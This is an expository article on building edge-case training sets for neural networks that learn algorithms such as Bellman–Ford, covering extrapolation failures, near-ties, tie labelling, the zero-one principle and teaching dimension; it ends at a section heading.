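# Designing edge-case training sets for learned algorithms, and whether they improve extrapolation

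## Learned algorithms and why random training instances miss edge cases

A learned algorithm is a procedure that a neural network has acquired from examples rather than one a programmer has written as code. The examples pair inputs with the right outputs, or with every intermediate state of the computation. Researchers have trained networks this way to sort lists, multiply long numbers, search graphs and find shortest paths. Ordinary code already does these tasks perfectly, but they are useful for studying how neural networks learn. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient by a researcher in the field, points out that they offer unlimited data and a target function that everyone can write down. They are also a severe test of extrapolation, because classical algorithms work on inputs far larger than any their designers looked at, while neural networks often fail on inputs far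 larger than those in their training data.

Training sets usually consist of randomly drawn instances. A network trained on such a set often does very well on new random instances but fails on unusual ones, such as a long chain of steps, two routes of almost equal length, or an edge of weight zero. Instances like these, at the extremes of what an algorithm must handle, are its edge cases. A designed set is a training set built to contain them.

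### The Bellman–Ford update

Shortest paths are a convenient running example. The input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each edge has a weight, such as the length of a road, and one node is the source. The task is to find every node's distance from the source along the path with the smallest total weight.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps a current estimate $d_v$ for each node $v$. At the start the source has 0 and every other node has infinity. Then all nodes apply the same update at once, again and again:

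$$d_v^{\text{new}} = \min\left(d_v,\ \min_{u} \,(d_u + w_{uv})\right)$$

Here $u$ runs over the neighbours of $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between them. Each node's value is updated to the best one available through its neighbours, or stays the same if none is better.

An example graph has four nodes, S, A, B and C, with S as the source. Its edges are S–A with weight 2, S–B with weight 6, A–B with weight 1 and B–C with weight 3.

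| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In round 1, only the neighbours of S receive a finite value. In round 2, B's value drops from 6 to 3 because the path through A gives 2 + 1. In the same round, C's value becomes 6 + 3 = 9, based on B's old value, and it drops to 6 in round 3. A fourth round changes nothing.

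After $k$ rounds, each value is the length of the shortest route that uses at most $k$ edges. With $n$ nodes and no negative weights, $n-1$ rounds are therefore always enough. A path graph, whose nodes form a single line, needs all $n-1$ rounds when the source is at one end. In the example, C's answer depends on B's, which depends on A's. A procedure that stopped after two rounds would return 9 for C, which is the length of a real route but not the shortest one.

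### A network with the same shape

A message-passing network is a graph neural network in which each node holds a state, usually a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates it from its neighbours' states and the edge weights. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, study the version with min aggregation, which combines the incoming messages by taking their minimum:

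$$h_v^{\text{new}} = f_{\text{up}}\left(\min_{u} f_{\text{agg}}(h_u, w_{uv}),\ h_v\right)$$

Both $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small neural networks, and training sets their weights. The parts line up with Bellman–Ford as follows.

| Bellman–Ford | Network |
|---|---|
| Current distance $d_u$ | Node state $h_u$ |
| Offer $d_u + w_{uv}$ | Message $f_{\text{agg}}(h_u, w_{uv})$ |
| Choice of the smallest offer | Min aggregation |
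| Keeping the old value | A message from the node to itself, over an edge of weight 0 |
| One round | One layer, or one repetition of a shared layer |

If $f_{\text{agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ passes the minimum through unchanged, the network computes the table above exactly. Nerem and colleagues represent infinity with a number larger than the sum of all edge weights. Many other networks in this literature take a maximum rather than a minimum. The difference is small because negating the messages before and after a maximum turns it into a minimum, as *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) notes.

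Although the right weights exist, training may find others, because $f_{\text{agg}}$ could also compute $d_u + 0.9\,w_{uv}$ or another function that happens to work on the training graphs. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on 20-node graphs to imitate Bellman–Ford step by step, and scored them on whether they named the right predecessor, the neighbour through which the shortest path arrives. On the final step, the network with max aggregation scored 96.8% at 20 nodes and 88.8% at 100 nodes, while one that averaged its messages scored 93.2% and 43.9%. Averaging the offers does not generally give the best offer, but training found weights that made it nearly as accurate as max aggregation on the small graphs.

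A rule of that sort, right on most training instances without being the algorithm, is a shortcut. The Gradient calls them "clever hacks".

### Three kinds of extrapolation

Extrapolation means accuracy on inputs outside the training distribution, and an input can lie outside it in at least three ways.

It can be larger. The max-aggregation network of Veličković and colleagues fell from 96.8% at 20 nodes to 67.7% at 1,500.

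A test instance can differ in structure from the training instances. When the same researchers trained a network only on Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each possible edge is present independently with the same probability, it scored 93.9% on 100-node graphs of that kind and 63.3% on trees of the same size. When they trained on trees instead, it scored 97.3% on trees and 64.0% on graphs made of four dense communities.

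A test instance can also contain numbers unlike those seen in training. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 16-node graphs whose node indices were given as numbers evenly spaced between 0 and 1. A model with perfect accuracy on depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before turning back, failed on 16-node graphs that differed only in having indices from 0 to 0.25.

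Different kinds of distribution shift tend to occur together. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with a fixed edge probability, for example, a larger graph also gives each node more neighbours. Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two effects by using regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. For depth-first search, the model's output was entirely correct on only 3.7% of graphs when the size doubled, compared with 81.6% when the number of neighbours doubled. Prim's algorithm, which finds the lightest set of edges connecting all nodes, showed the opposite pattern, with 53.2% correct when the size doubled and 4.5% when the number of neighbours doubled. A single score for "out-of-distribution accuracy" can therefore hide poor performance on one kind of shift.

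Changes in size and structure can also do harm only in combination. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla et al., 2023) trained networks on sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested one on Dijkstra's algorithm, another method for shortest paths. It scored 99.5% on 16-node Delaunay graphs, which are flat triangular meshes, so the new structure alone did no harm. At 1,600 nodes, it scored 92.2% on Erdős–Rényi graphs and 51.0% on Delaunay graphs. This is probably because crossing a large mesh takes tens of edges, while crossing a large random graph takes only a few.

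Long chains also produce out-of-range values, because distances add up. Even a network that executes the algorithm exactly can only handle values up to some limit. The construction in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) stores every variable in $l$ bits, so it handles at most $2^l - 1$ nodes and no path longer than $2^l - 1$.

### Why the usual guarantees do not apply

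Learning theory does offer guarantees for random training data. In the simplest version, $m$ training instances come independently from a distribution $D$, and the network can compute any one of $|H|$ functions. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such function $f$ satisfies

$$\text{err}_D(f) \le \text{err}_{\text{train}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The error on the left is an average over the same $D$ that supplied the training set, so the inequality does not bound the error on a distribution over larger graphs. As Nerem and colleagues note, graphs of a new size belong to a different space, so the training and test distributions do not overlap, and reweighting the training instances cannot repair the bound.

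Even within $D$, the guarantee is weak on rare inputs. A function that fails on every instance of some edge case, and nowhere else, has an error equal to that case's probability. With 1,000 training instances and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is about 0.04 for a class containing one function, and larger for any real network. The guarantee therefore still allows a function to fail on every instance of an edge case rarer than one in 25.

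Some theory extends to larger graphs, but it assumes that removing nodes from a graph doesn't change the right answers for the remaining nodes. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that algorithmic tasks break this assumption. The four-node example is one such case, because deleting A increases B's distance from 3 to 6.

### What random sampling leaves out

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), a widely used suite of 30 textbook algorithms, is a typical example of random sampling. Its graph inputs are mostly Erdős–Rényi, with weights and other scalars drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The edge probability is one half in most cases, according to Mahdavi and colleagues. Each algorithm has 1,000 training runs on inputs of 16 nodes and 32 test runs on inputs of 64 nodes.

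At that probability every graph on 16 nodes is equally likely, which sounds like thorough coverage. Almost all of those graphs look alike, however. The number of edges clusters around half the possible number, each node has about half the others as neighbours, and nearly everything is close to everything else. Two nodes are more than two edges apart only if they share no edge (probability 1/2) and none of the other $n-2$ nodes is a neighbour of both (probability 3/4 for each). The chance is

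$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{n-2}$$

For 16 nodes this is about 0.9%, or roughly one pair per graph. For 64 nodes it is about nine in a billion, so only about one graph in 55,000 contains such a pair. Liu and Saunders (2018), in *Sieve Methods in Random Graph Theory*, state that as the graph grows, the probability that its diameter (the greatest distance between two connected nodes, in edges) equals 2 tends to 1. The test graphs, which are supposed to be harder, therefore tend to have smaller diameters than the training graphs.

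When all weights are 1, a rule with no iteration can estimate the shortest-path distance between two nodes by answering 1 if they share an edge and 2 otherwise. This rule is right for 99.1% of pairs in the 16-node training graphs and practically every pair in the 64-node test graphs, so it would appear to extrapolate perfectly on this kind of benchmark. On a 16-node path graph, however, it is right for only 29 of 120 pairs. Random training data is very unlikely to include a path graph that would correct the rule, since the probability that a random 16-node graph is a path is about $8 \times 10^{-24}$.

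With random weights, the lightest route may use more edges than the most direct one, but still far fewer than $n-1$. Distances are also somewhat longer in sparser graphs. Lecture slides by Šubelj give the distances in a random graph as about $\ln n / \ln k$, where $k$ is the average number of neighbours. For 1,600 nodes with seven or eight neighbours each, that is still less than four edges, whereas a path on as many nodes has a diameter of 1,599.

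If an edge case has probability $q$, a shortcut that fails only on that case adds at most $q$ times the largest possible loss to the expected training loss. With $q$ at one in 10,000 and 1,000 random training instances, about nine training sets in ten contain no example of the case. In those sets the failure adds nothing to the training loss, so gradient descent has no error to correct.

Some edge cases are missing from training data because the sampling method excludes them. Veličković and colleagues drew their weights from the range 0.2 to 1, which rules out zero weights and makes exact ties almost impossible. They did this deliberately because a unique right answer simplifies scoring, and they left corner cases to later work. *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) found that its networks confused numbers that were close together, so it used very close weights in half of its shortest-path training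 examples.

A training set can also be consistent with more than one algorithm. Mahdavi and colleagues observe that breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, and depth-first search return the same output on every tree. Training on more trees therefore can't teach a network to prefer one over the other. More random data helps up to a point. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 instances, average test accuracy rose from 60.9% to 69.2%, but they describe this as a remedy for scarce data, not a solution. Accuracy on held-out random instances also doesn't reveal which models have the problem. On one task, finding the nodes whose removal disconnects a graph, all of their architectures reached 100% on the training distribution but between 69% and 88% outside it.

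### The Neural GPU

The best-known early demonstration concerned arithmetic. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever presented in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), applies the same few layers as many times as its input is long, so it can take numbers of any length. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained such models on addition with 20-digit numbers. The models got more than 99% of much longer random sums right, where a single wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as a failure.

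The models failed on inputs with a regular structure. Most of those trained on decimal addition became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than about six digits, which random digits almost never require. The researchers then added training examples with long carries. The numbers in training had 20 digits, so no carry could exceed 20 steps, and the models usually handled carries of length 20 but failed at 30.

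A model that multiplied 2 × 2 correctly got it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, and one model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits padded this way. Models that differed only in their random starting weights failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several models removed the problem. However, all of the models failed on long carries.

Price and colleagues also trained 1,121 copies of the decimal addition model from different random starts. In 94% of them, the error rate rose above 50% at carries of 7 to 9 digits. About 5.5% stayed below that rate until carries reached at least 33 digits, and the best model did so until 112. All of these models had learned from the same kind of data, so random sums were evidently compatible with several procedures, and chance determined which one each model learned.

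These are small models from a decade ago, but the same pattern appears in transformers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a transformer that is almost perfect on random graphs and almost always wrong on graphs made of two separate chains.

### Two uses of "edge case"

The literature uses "edge case" for two kinds of instance that serve different purposes in a training set. The padded 2 × 2 is an example of the first, and the long carry of the second.

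One sort of edge case is degenerate, meaning it is so simple that only a single operation matters. The smallest training graphs of Nerem and colleagues are paths of one or two edges. If a single edge of weight 5 leaves the source, the right answer is 5. There is no competing route, so a wrong answer must come from the way the network adds. *MINAR* (2026) trains on the same family of small path graphs, then tests on cycles and on complete and random graphs of up to 200 nodes.

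The other kind of instance is hard because it requires many dependent steps, as a long path does. Such instances expose errors that are barely visible after a single step. Suppose a network returns 1.01 times the correct sum at every step. On one edge of weight 1, its answer is 1% too large, which a training loss may well tolerate. On a path of 100 such edges, its answer is 72% too large. The long path reveals only that something is wrong, so the single edge is still useful for locating the error.

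The term "adversarial" needs a similar caution. Price and colleagues compared the failures they found to adversarial examples, a term from image recognition for pictures that look ordinary to a person but fool a classifier. In work on learned algorithms, an adversarial instance is one that a person or search program has chosen because it exposes an error. That person is usually the researcher who trained the network, so the term doesn't imply an attack.

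## Turning an algorithm's edge cases into small instances

Random sampling leaves out edge cases, so a designer has to write them. A systematic way is to go through each comparison, sum, loop and initial value in the algorithm and name a simpler shortcut that a network could use instead and that usually gives the same answer. The designer then builds the smallest instance on which the shortcut and the algorithm give different answers. Small instances are easy to check by hand, and because they involve few operations, the cause of a wrong answer is easy to find.

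For Bellman–Ford with source S, the list might begin as follows.

| Part of the algorithm | Possible shortcut | Instance | Right answer | Answer with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity as initial value | Use 10 for "not reached yet" | S–A with weight 12 | A is at 12 | 10 |
| Adding the edge weight | Ignore weights and count edges | S–C with weight 10; S–A, A–B and B–C with weight 1 each | C is at 3, through B | 10, directly from S |
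| Adding the neighbour's distance | Compare only the last edge | S–A with weight 2, A–B with weight 3, S–B with weight 4 | B is at 4, directly from S | 5, through A |
| Keeping the old value | Always take the best new offer | S–A with weight 5, run for two rounds | A is at 5 | ∞ |
| Repeating the update | Stop after $k$ rounds | A path of $k+1$ edges of weight 1 | The last node is at $k+1$ | ∞ |

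Hop counting fails on the graph with the edge of weight 10 because it picks the route with the fewest edges. An alternative route with two edges of weight 1 would be enough to cause this failure. With three, a network that stops after two rounds also fails, because C's value only drops from 10 to 3 in the third round. A network that answers 10 could therefore be using either shortcut. Adding the two-edge version tells them apart, because a network that stops after two rounds gets that one right.

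The weights may have to change to fit the range a network accepts. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the algorithm's choices unchanged, so a direct edge of weight 10 and a three-edge route of 1 + 1 + 1 can become 1 and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1. Adding the same number to every weight can change the right answer. If 5 is added to each of the original weights, the direct edge has weight 15 and the three-edge route totals 18, so the direct edge becomes the right answer.

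In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković diagnosed possible shortcuts by comparing a trained network's outputs with those of three faulty versions of Bellman–Ford. "Greedy-Ford" compares only edge weights, "Decay-Ford" multiplies distances by a constant, and "Noisy-Ford" adds a little noise to distances. The network's predictions were far from Greedy-Ford's but close to those of the other two, and closest of all to the true algorithm's. This is good evidence against the greedy shortcut. The comparison is less informative about the other two, because the network can be close to Decay-Ford, Noisy-Ford and the true algorithm only if all three mostly agree on the test graphs. Telling them apart requires instances on which they differ.

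The list includes only the edge cases its designer thought of. Automatic search can find failures that nobody anticipated, but it works better when the designer has some idea of where to look.

### Zero weights, unreachable nodes and exact ties

A single edge of weight 0 is the smallest possible test of whether a network distinguishes a zero-weight edge from a missing one. If S–A has weight 0, then A is at distance 0, but a network that treats the edge as missing outputs ∞. The input format can cause this error. In the data that Mirjanić and colleagues used, a weight of 0 meant that there was no edge, so they avoided very small weights. If a designer gave S–A a weight of 0 in such a data set, the input would contain no edge between S and A, but the label would still put A at distance 0. The format needs a separate marker for whether an edge exists.

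An unreachable node with no edges tests only the initial value. Two nodes A and B that share an edge but have no connection to S test more, because each receives an offer from the other in every round. The right answer is ∞ for both. If the network represents infinity with a large number $M$, the offers are $M + w$ and both nodes should stay at $M$. If the network doesn't keep old values, both nodes' values will rise by $w$ each round.

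The simplest exact tie is a square in which S–A, S–B, A–T and B–T all have weight 1. T is at distance 2 from S through either A or B. Deleting B should leave T's distance unchanged, because the minimum of two equal distances is that same distance. A network that partly adds its messages would give different answers with and without B.

### A graph full of near-ties

When two routes are exactly tied, either choice is right, but when their lengths differ slightly, the network has to compute both accurately enough to find the shorter one.

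A row of diamonds produces many such choices in a small graph. In each diamond, two arms of two edges each connect one joint to the next. A row of four diamonds has 13 nodes and 16 edges. One arm of each diamond has a total weight of 1. The other arm's total is larger by 0.08 in the first diamond, 0.04 in the second, 0.02 in the third and 0.01 in the fourth.

A route from end to end takes one arm in each diamond, so there are $2^4 = 16$ routes. Because each extra is twice the next, the 16 totals are all different, and they run from 4.00 to 4.15 in steps of 0.01. Bellman–Ford never compares all 16 because each joint passes on only its best value, so only four of its comparisons affect the result.

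| Joint | Better offer | Other offer | Difference relative to the better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.01 | 0.25% |

Putting the smallest extra last makes the final choice as hard as possible, because the gap is smallest where the distances are largest. In the first diamond, the same extra would give 1.00 against 1.01, a difference of 1%. The designer should also randomize which arm is shorter and how the nodes are numbered. Otherwise a network that receives node numbers as input could learn to prefer, say, the lower-numbered neighbour.

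How much a small error matters depends on the output. Suppose the true offers are $a < b$ and the network computes $a'$ and $b'$, each off by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$|\min(a', b') - a| \le \varepsilon$$

whichever offer wins. The choice between them, on the other hand, is only safe if $b - a > 2\varepsilon$. At the last joint, let the network overestimate the better offer by 0.006 and underestimate the other by the same amount. It then compares 4.006 with 4.004. If the output is a distance, the answer is 4.004, which is 0.1% too large, and a typical training loss would hardly register it. If the output is the predecessor node, the answer is simply wrong. The same errors at the third joint would give 3.006 against 3.014 and do no harm.

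A wrong predecessor here makes the route only 0.25% longer than the best one, which would be fine for many purposes. The error matters more when the goal is to test whether a network has learned the algorithm, or when later steps depend on the choice.

### Errors that preserve the order

Some errors never reverse a choice, however large they are. If a network returned 1.01 times every true offer, it would compare 4.04 with 4.0501 at the last joint and still choose correctly. It would also choose correctly if it returned any other strictly increasing function of the true offers.

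Mirjanić and colleagues describe a more general case, which they take from Johnson's algorithm for shortest paths. Give each node $v$ an arbitrary number $h(v)$, and replace the weight of every edge from $u$ to $v$ by

$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

Along a route from the source $s$ to a node $v$, the $h$ value of each intermediate node is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. The lengths of all routes to $v$ therefore change by the same amount, $h(s) - h(v)$. The distances can all change while every predecessor stays the same. A network whose errors had this form would score badly on distances and perfectly on predecessors.

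Errors that build up with each edge need a different test. The earlier network, which returns 1.01 times the correct sum at every step, picks the wrong route when it must choose between one edge of weight 3.02 and three edges of weight 1. The three-edge route is shorter, at 3, but the network computes 3.060 for it and 3.050 for the single edge, because it multiplies the first weight on the three-edge route by 1.01 three times. The row of diamonds would not have exposed this error, because both arms of each diamond have the same number of edges. A training set designed for near-ties therefore also needs pairs of routes with different numbers of edges.

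### Networks that cannot tell similar values apart

Near-ties also cause errors in networks trained on ordinary random graphs. In 2023, Mirjanić and colleagues trained a network to imitate Bellman–Ford. The network never found the right predecessor for only about 1% of nodes. In nearly all its other mistakes, it had found the right predecessor and then switched to a wrong one, which the real algorithm never does. It typically switched when two routes had similar lengths.

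One of their examples has ten nodes. After four steps, every node reached so far had the right predecessor, but in the fifth and last step the network changed three of these predecessors to wrong ones. The predicted lengths of the two routes it was comparing were 1.69 and 1.6 for the first node, 1.41 and 1.45 for the second, and 1.79 and 1.71 for the third. These gaps are between 3% and 6%, so by this measure the network would already struggle at the second diamond.

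The researchers called this "loss of resolution" and suspected that max aggregation causes it. When a network takes the maximum of several messages, only the largest one affects the output, so only that one receives a gradient during training. If two messages are almost equal and the network picks the wrong one, training adjusts only that message. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately from the remedy they built on it.

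Their remedy was to replace the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average in which larger messages get much larger weights:

$$z = \sum_j \frac{e^{m_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{m_k/T}}\, m_j$$

The temperature $T$ controls how close this is to a maximum. They set it to 0.01. If the messages were just the negated lengths −4.00 and −4.01, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, so both would receive a gradient. The output would be −4.0027 instead of the exact maximum, −4.00. With lengths of 1.00 and 1.08, the message for the shorter length would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

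They also proposed a remedy for a separate problem, values outside the training range. A simplified network's accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on sparser graphs, where distances are longer, and recovered when they scaled down the graphs' weights to shorten the distances. They therefore tried decay, which multiplies every node's state by 0.9 after each step to keep the numbers small. Softmax alone raised accuracy on the sparser graphs to 96.5%. Triplet-GMPNN, the larger network they used for their main benchmark, handled long distances well without any change.

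On the CLRS benchmark, the results were mixed.

| | Unchanged | Softmax | Decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms on which it scored best | 11 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Algorithms on which it beat the unchanged network | – | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Bellman–Ford accuracy | 98.7% | 98.8% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Floyd–Warshall accuracy | 8.6% | 25.8% | 18.9% | 32.5% |
| Insertion sort accuracy | 69.4% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 61.7% |

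Mirjanić and colleagues point out that a modified network scored best on 19 of the 30 algorithms. But they compared three modified networks with only one unchanged network. If all four were equally good, the unchanged network would come first on seven or eight algorithms by chance, and it came first on 11. Softmax alone beat it on exactly half of the algorithms. On a plainer message-passing network, softmax won on 18 of 30. The large gain on Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, may well be real, though results varied widely between runs. On Bellman–Ford, the algorithm that motivated the change, the gain of about 0.1 percentage points is smaller than the variation between training runs.

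Later work found a further difficulty with softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that its weights must spread out as the number of items grows. If the inputs to the softmax always lie within a range of width $\delta$, then with $n$ items each weight $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/T} \le \alpha \le \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/T}$$

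and so every weight goes to zero as $n$ increases, including that of the largest item. They measured an average $\delta$ of about 5.7 in Gemma 2B, a small language model. With $T = 1$ and all other items at the bottom of that range, the largest item would get 95% of the weight among 16 items, 82% among 64 and 16% among 1,600. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its weights were sharply concentrated on that item at the training size, then spread out as they doubled the size of the set.

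At a temperature of 0.01, this is not a problem when choosing between clearly different routes, but it can still blur near-ties. If 15 routes are each 0.01 longer than the best one, the best one gets only 15% of the weight. Lowering the temperature after training sharpens the weights again, and the 2024 work proposes adjusting the temperature to the input as an ad hoc fix. It warns against going all the way to zero, because if the wrong item has the largest value, a sharper choice makes the answer worse.

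None of these experiments changed the training data, so the benchmark results can't show whether training on near-tie graphs would restore resolution better than softmax does.

### Labelling instances with several correct answers

When equally short paths reach a node through different predecessors, the node has one correct distance but more than one correct predecessor. The CLRS benchmark generates its labels by running each algorithm with a fixed tie-breaking rule, so the label includes only one of those predecessors. Training on that label penalizes a network for choosing another shortest path and rewards it for learning the tie-breaking rule, which typically follows the numbering of the nodes and has nothing to do with shortest paths.

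The easiest solution is to train on distances for instances with exact ties and use predecessors only for the rest. If the task requires predecessors, the label can include all the correct ones. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, ran each algorithm 20 times on every graph with random tie-breaking. If node A was B's predecessor in half the runs, the label gave A a probability of 0.5. They trained the network to match these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Using 50 or 100 runs instead of 20 changed the labels too little to justify the extra computation.

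They also had to create the ties, so they drew every weight from 1, 2 and 3. Even then, small graphs usually had only one solution.

When the label changes, the score has to change too. Kujawa and colleagues accepted any predecessors that gave routes of the right total length, and counted a graph as correct only if this held for every node. The largest training graphs had 16 nodes. Taking the most probable predecessor for each node gave a correct solution on all graphs with 5 nodes, 98% with 16 nodes and about 50% with 64 nodes. The 50% figure is less bad than it looks, because if errors on different nodes were independent, a network that got 99% of individual nodes right would solve only 53% of 64-node graphs completely.

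Labelling each node separately works for shortest paths because any combination of correct predecessors gives a correct solution. With positive weights, each predecessor is closer to the source than its node, so following predecessors always leads back to the source. In depth-first search, predecessors that are each correct can be invalid together. If three nodes are all connected to each other, a search from node 0 visits either 1 and then 2, or 2 and then 1. Node 1's predecessor is therefore 0 or 2, and node 2's is 0 or 1, each with probability one half. Of the four combinations, choosing 0 for both is not a depth-first search, and choosing 2 for node 1 and 1 for node 2 gives a loop. Even when Kujawa and colleagues sampled from the true probabilities on 16-node graphs, at most 18% of the results were valid.

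Zero weights cause the same problem in shortest paths. If S–A and S–B have weight 3 and A–B has weight 0, then A and B can each be the other's predecessor without increasing the distance from S. Each choice passes a check on distances alone, but together they form a loop that never reaches S. For such graphs, the label should be a complete set of predecessors, or the designer should require the tied route with the fewest edges. In this example, the fewest-edges rule makes S the only correct predecessor for both A and B.

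### When a few extreme inputs provably suffice

Listing cases by hand does not guarantee that the list is complete. Such guarantees exist for some restricted kinds of procedure, and the best known is for sorting networks.

A sorting network is a sequence of comparators that doesn't depend on the data; it is not a neural network. Each comparator looks at two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. Five comparators can sort four numbers: compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 3.

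By the zero-one principle, such a network sorts every list of $n$ numbers if it sorts every length-$n$ list of zeros and ones. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) notes that this reduces the test from all $n!$ orderings of $n$ different numbers to $2^n$ binary lists. Comparators leave sorted lists unchanged, so the $n+1$ binary lists already in order need no testing, which leaves $2^n - n - 1$. For $n = 4$, that is 11 inputs instead of 24.

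The proof uses a single fact about comparators. If $f$ is a function that never decreases, then

$$\min(f(x), f(y)) = f(\min(x, y))$$

and the same holds for the maximum. Applying $f$ to the inputs of a comparator therefore has the same effect as applying it to the outputs, and by repetition this is true of the whole network. Now suppose the network fails on some list, so that a larger number $b$ comes out ahead of a smaller number $a$. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if $x > a$ and 0 otherwise. Applying $f$ to the input gives a binary list, and the network's output on it has a 1 ahead of a 0. So any failure at all implies a failure on a binary list.

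If the last of the five comparators is missing, for example, the network fails on four of the 11 inputs: 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010.

None of the 11 is redundant. Parberry's *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* cites constructions that, for any unsorted binary list, give a comparator network that fails on that list and sorts every other binary list. Random tests can easily miss such a fault. Suppose a 16-input network fails on only one binary list, which contains eight ones. It then fails on a random ordering of 16 distinct numbers only if the eight largest are in the positions of those ones, a chance of 1 in 12,870. A test set of 1,000 random orderings would miss the fault about 93% of the time. The complete binary test has 65,519 inputs. Parberry proves that checking sorting networks is co-NP complete, even for fairly shallow ones, so a fast method that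 works in every case is unlikely to exist.

The principle does not carry over to shortest paths. Bellman–Ford takes minima, which are compatible with $f$, but it also adds edge weights to distances, and $f(d + w)$ is generally not $f(d) + f(w)$. For example, a path with three edges of weight 1 is shorter than a path with one edge of weight 10. If $f$ turns every positive weight into 1, the path lengths become 3 and 1, so the single-edge path becomes the shorter one.

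### Teaching sets

Learning theory has a more general version of the same idea. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a teacher who picks labelled examples to identify one target rule within a known class of rules $C$. A teaching set for a rule $c$ is a set of examples with which $c$ agrees and every other rule in the class disagrees somewhere. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of examples its hardest rule needs:

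$$\text{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \text{ teaches } c} |T|$$

For example, a rule might label a grid point positive if it lies inside a particular rectangle. A 20 × 20 grid has 400 points and 44,100 possible rectangles, but six examples are enough to identify any of them. Two are opposite corners of the rectangle, labelled positive, and the other four are points just outside each side, labelled negative. Any rectangle that fits these labels must include both corners, so it contains the whole target, and the negative points prevent it from being larger. In $d$ dimensions, $2 + 2d$ examples are enough, however fine the grid is.

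All six points lie at or next to an edge, and pairs of points on either side of a boundary serve the same purpose as near-ties in a graph. Locating the sides exactly from a random sample of the grid would take many more points.

Goldman and Kearns also show that finding the smallest teaching set is a covering problem. Each example eliminates, or covers, the rules that disagree with it, and the teacher has to cover every rule except the target with as few examples as possible. The table of shortcuts at the start of this section can be treated the same way, with shortcuts in place of rules. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, but a greedy method that always adds the example eliminating the most remaining candidates finds a cover whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

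### Why a neural network is harder to pin down

Both results depend on restricting the candidates. The 11 binary lists suffice because the candidate has to be a sequence of comparators. A neural network can pass the same test by counting. It adds the four inputs to get $s$, then sets output $i$ to $s - (4 - i)$, clipped to between 0 and 1. For any list of zeros and ones, this puts the right number of ones at the end. Given 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are already sorted, it returns 0, 0, 1 and 1. A very small network with standard components can compute this rule, so perfect accuracy on all binary inputs would be no evidence that a network had learned to sort.

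Goldman and Kearns give an extreme case. Their class contains one rule that labels every instance positive and, for each instance, a rule that labels only that instance negative. To teach the first rule, the teacher has to show every instance, because each example rules out only one competitor. A network large enough to memorise individual exceptions can represent such competitors for any algorithm.

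*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) explains that the classic theory also assumes a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples, and that the class of rules is usually finite or countable. Modern learners have real-valued parameters and pick a single rule by minimising a loss. This can help the teacher, since the training method may favour the right rule over other consistent ones, but a proof has to take the loss into account.

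Richer classes of classifiers also take more examples to teach. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) studies classifiers that transform their inputs and then draw a linear boundary. For inputs in $d$ dimensions and a polynomial transformation of degree $k$, the number of examples needed is proportional to $\binom{d+k-1}{k}$, under a mild condition on the data. With $d = 10$, that expression equals 10 for a linear boundary, 55 for degree 2 and 220 for degree 3. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows boundaries of almost any shape, no finite set of examples teaches the target exactly, but a finite set can get close.

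A proof that a few instances are enough to train a neural network has to restrict what the network can compute or which solutions training will accept. For Bellman–Ford, min aggregation provides part of this restriction by building the comparison into the architecture. A sparsity penalty restricts the network further by making the training loss grow with the number or size of the non-zero weights. With both in place, a handful of path graphs can determine the network's weights.

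## Path graphs that force a network to learn Bellman–Ford

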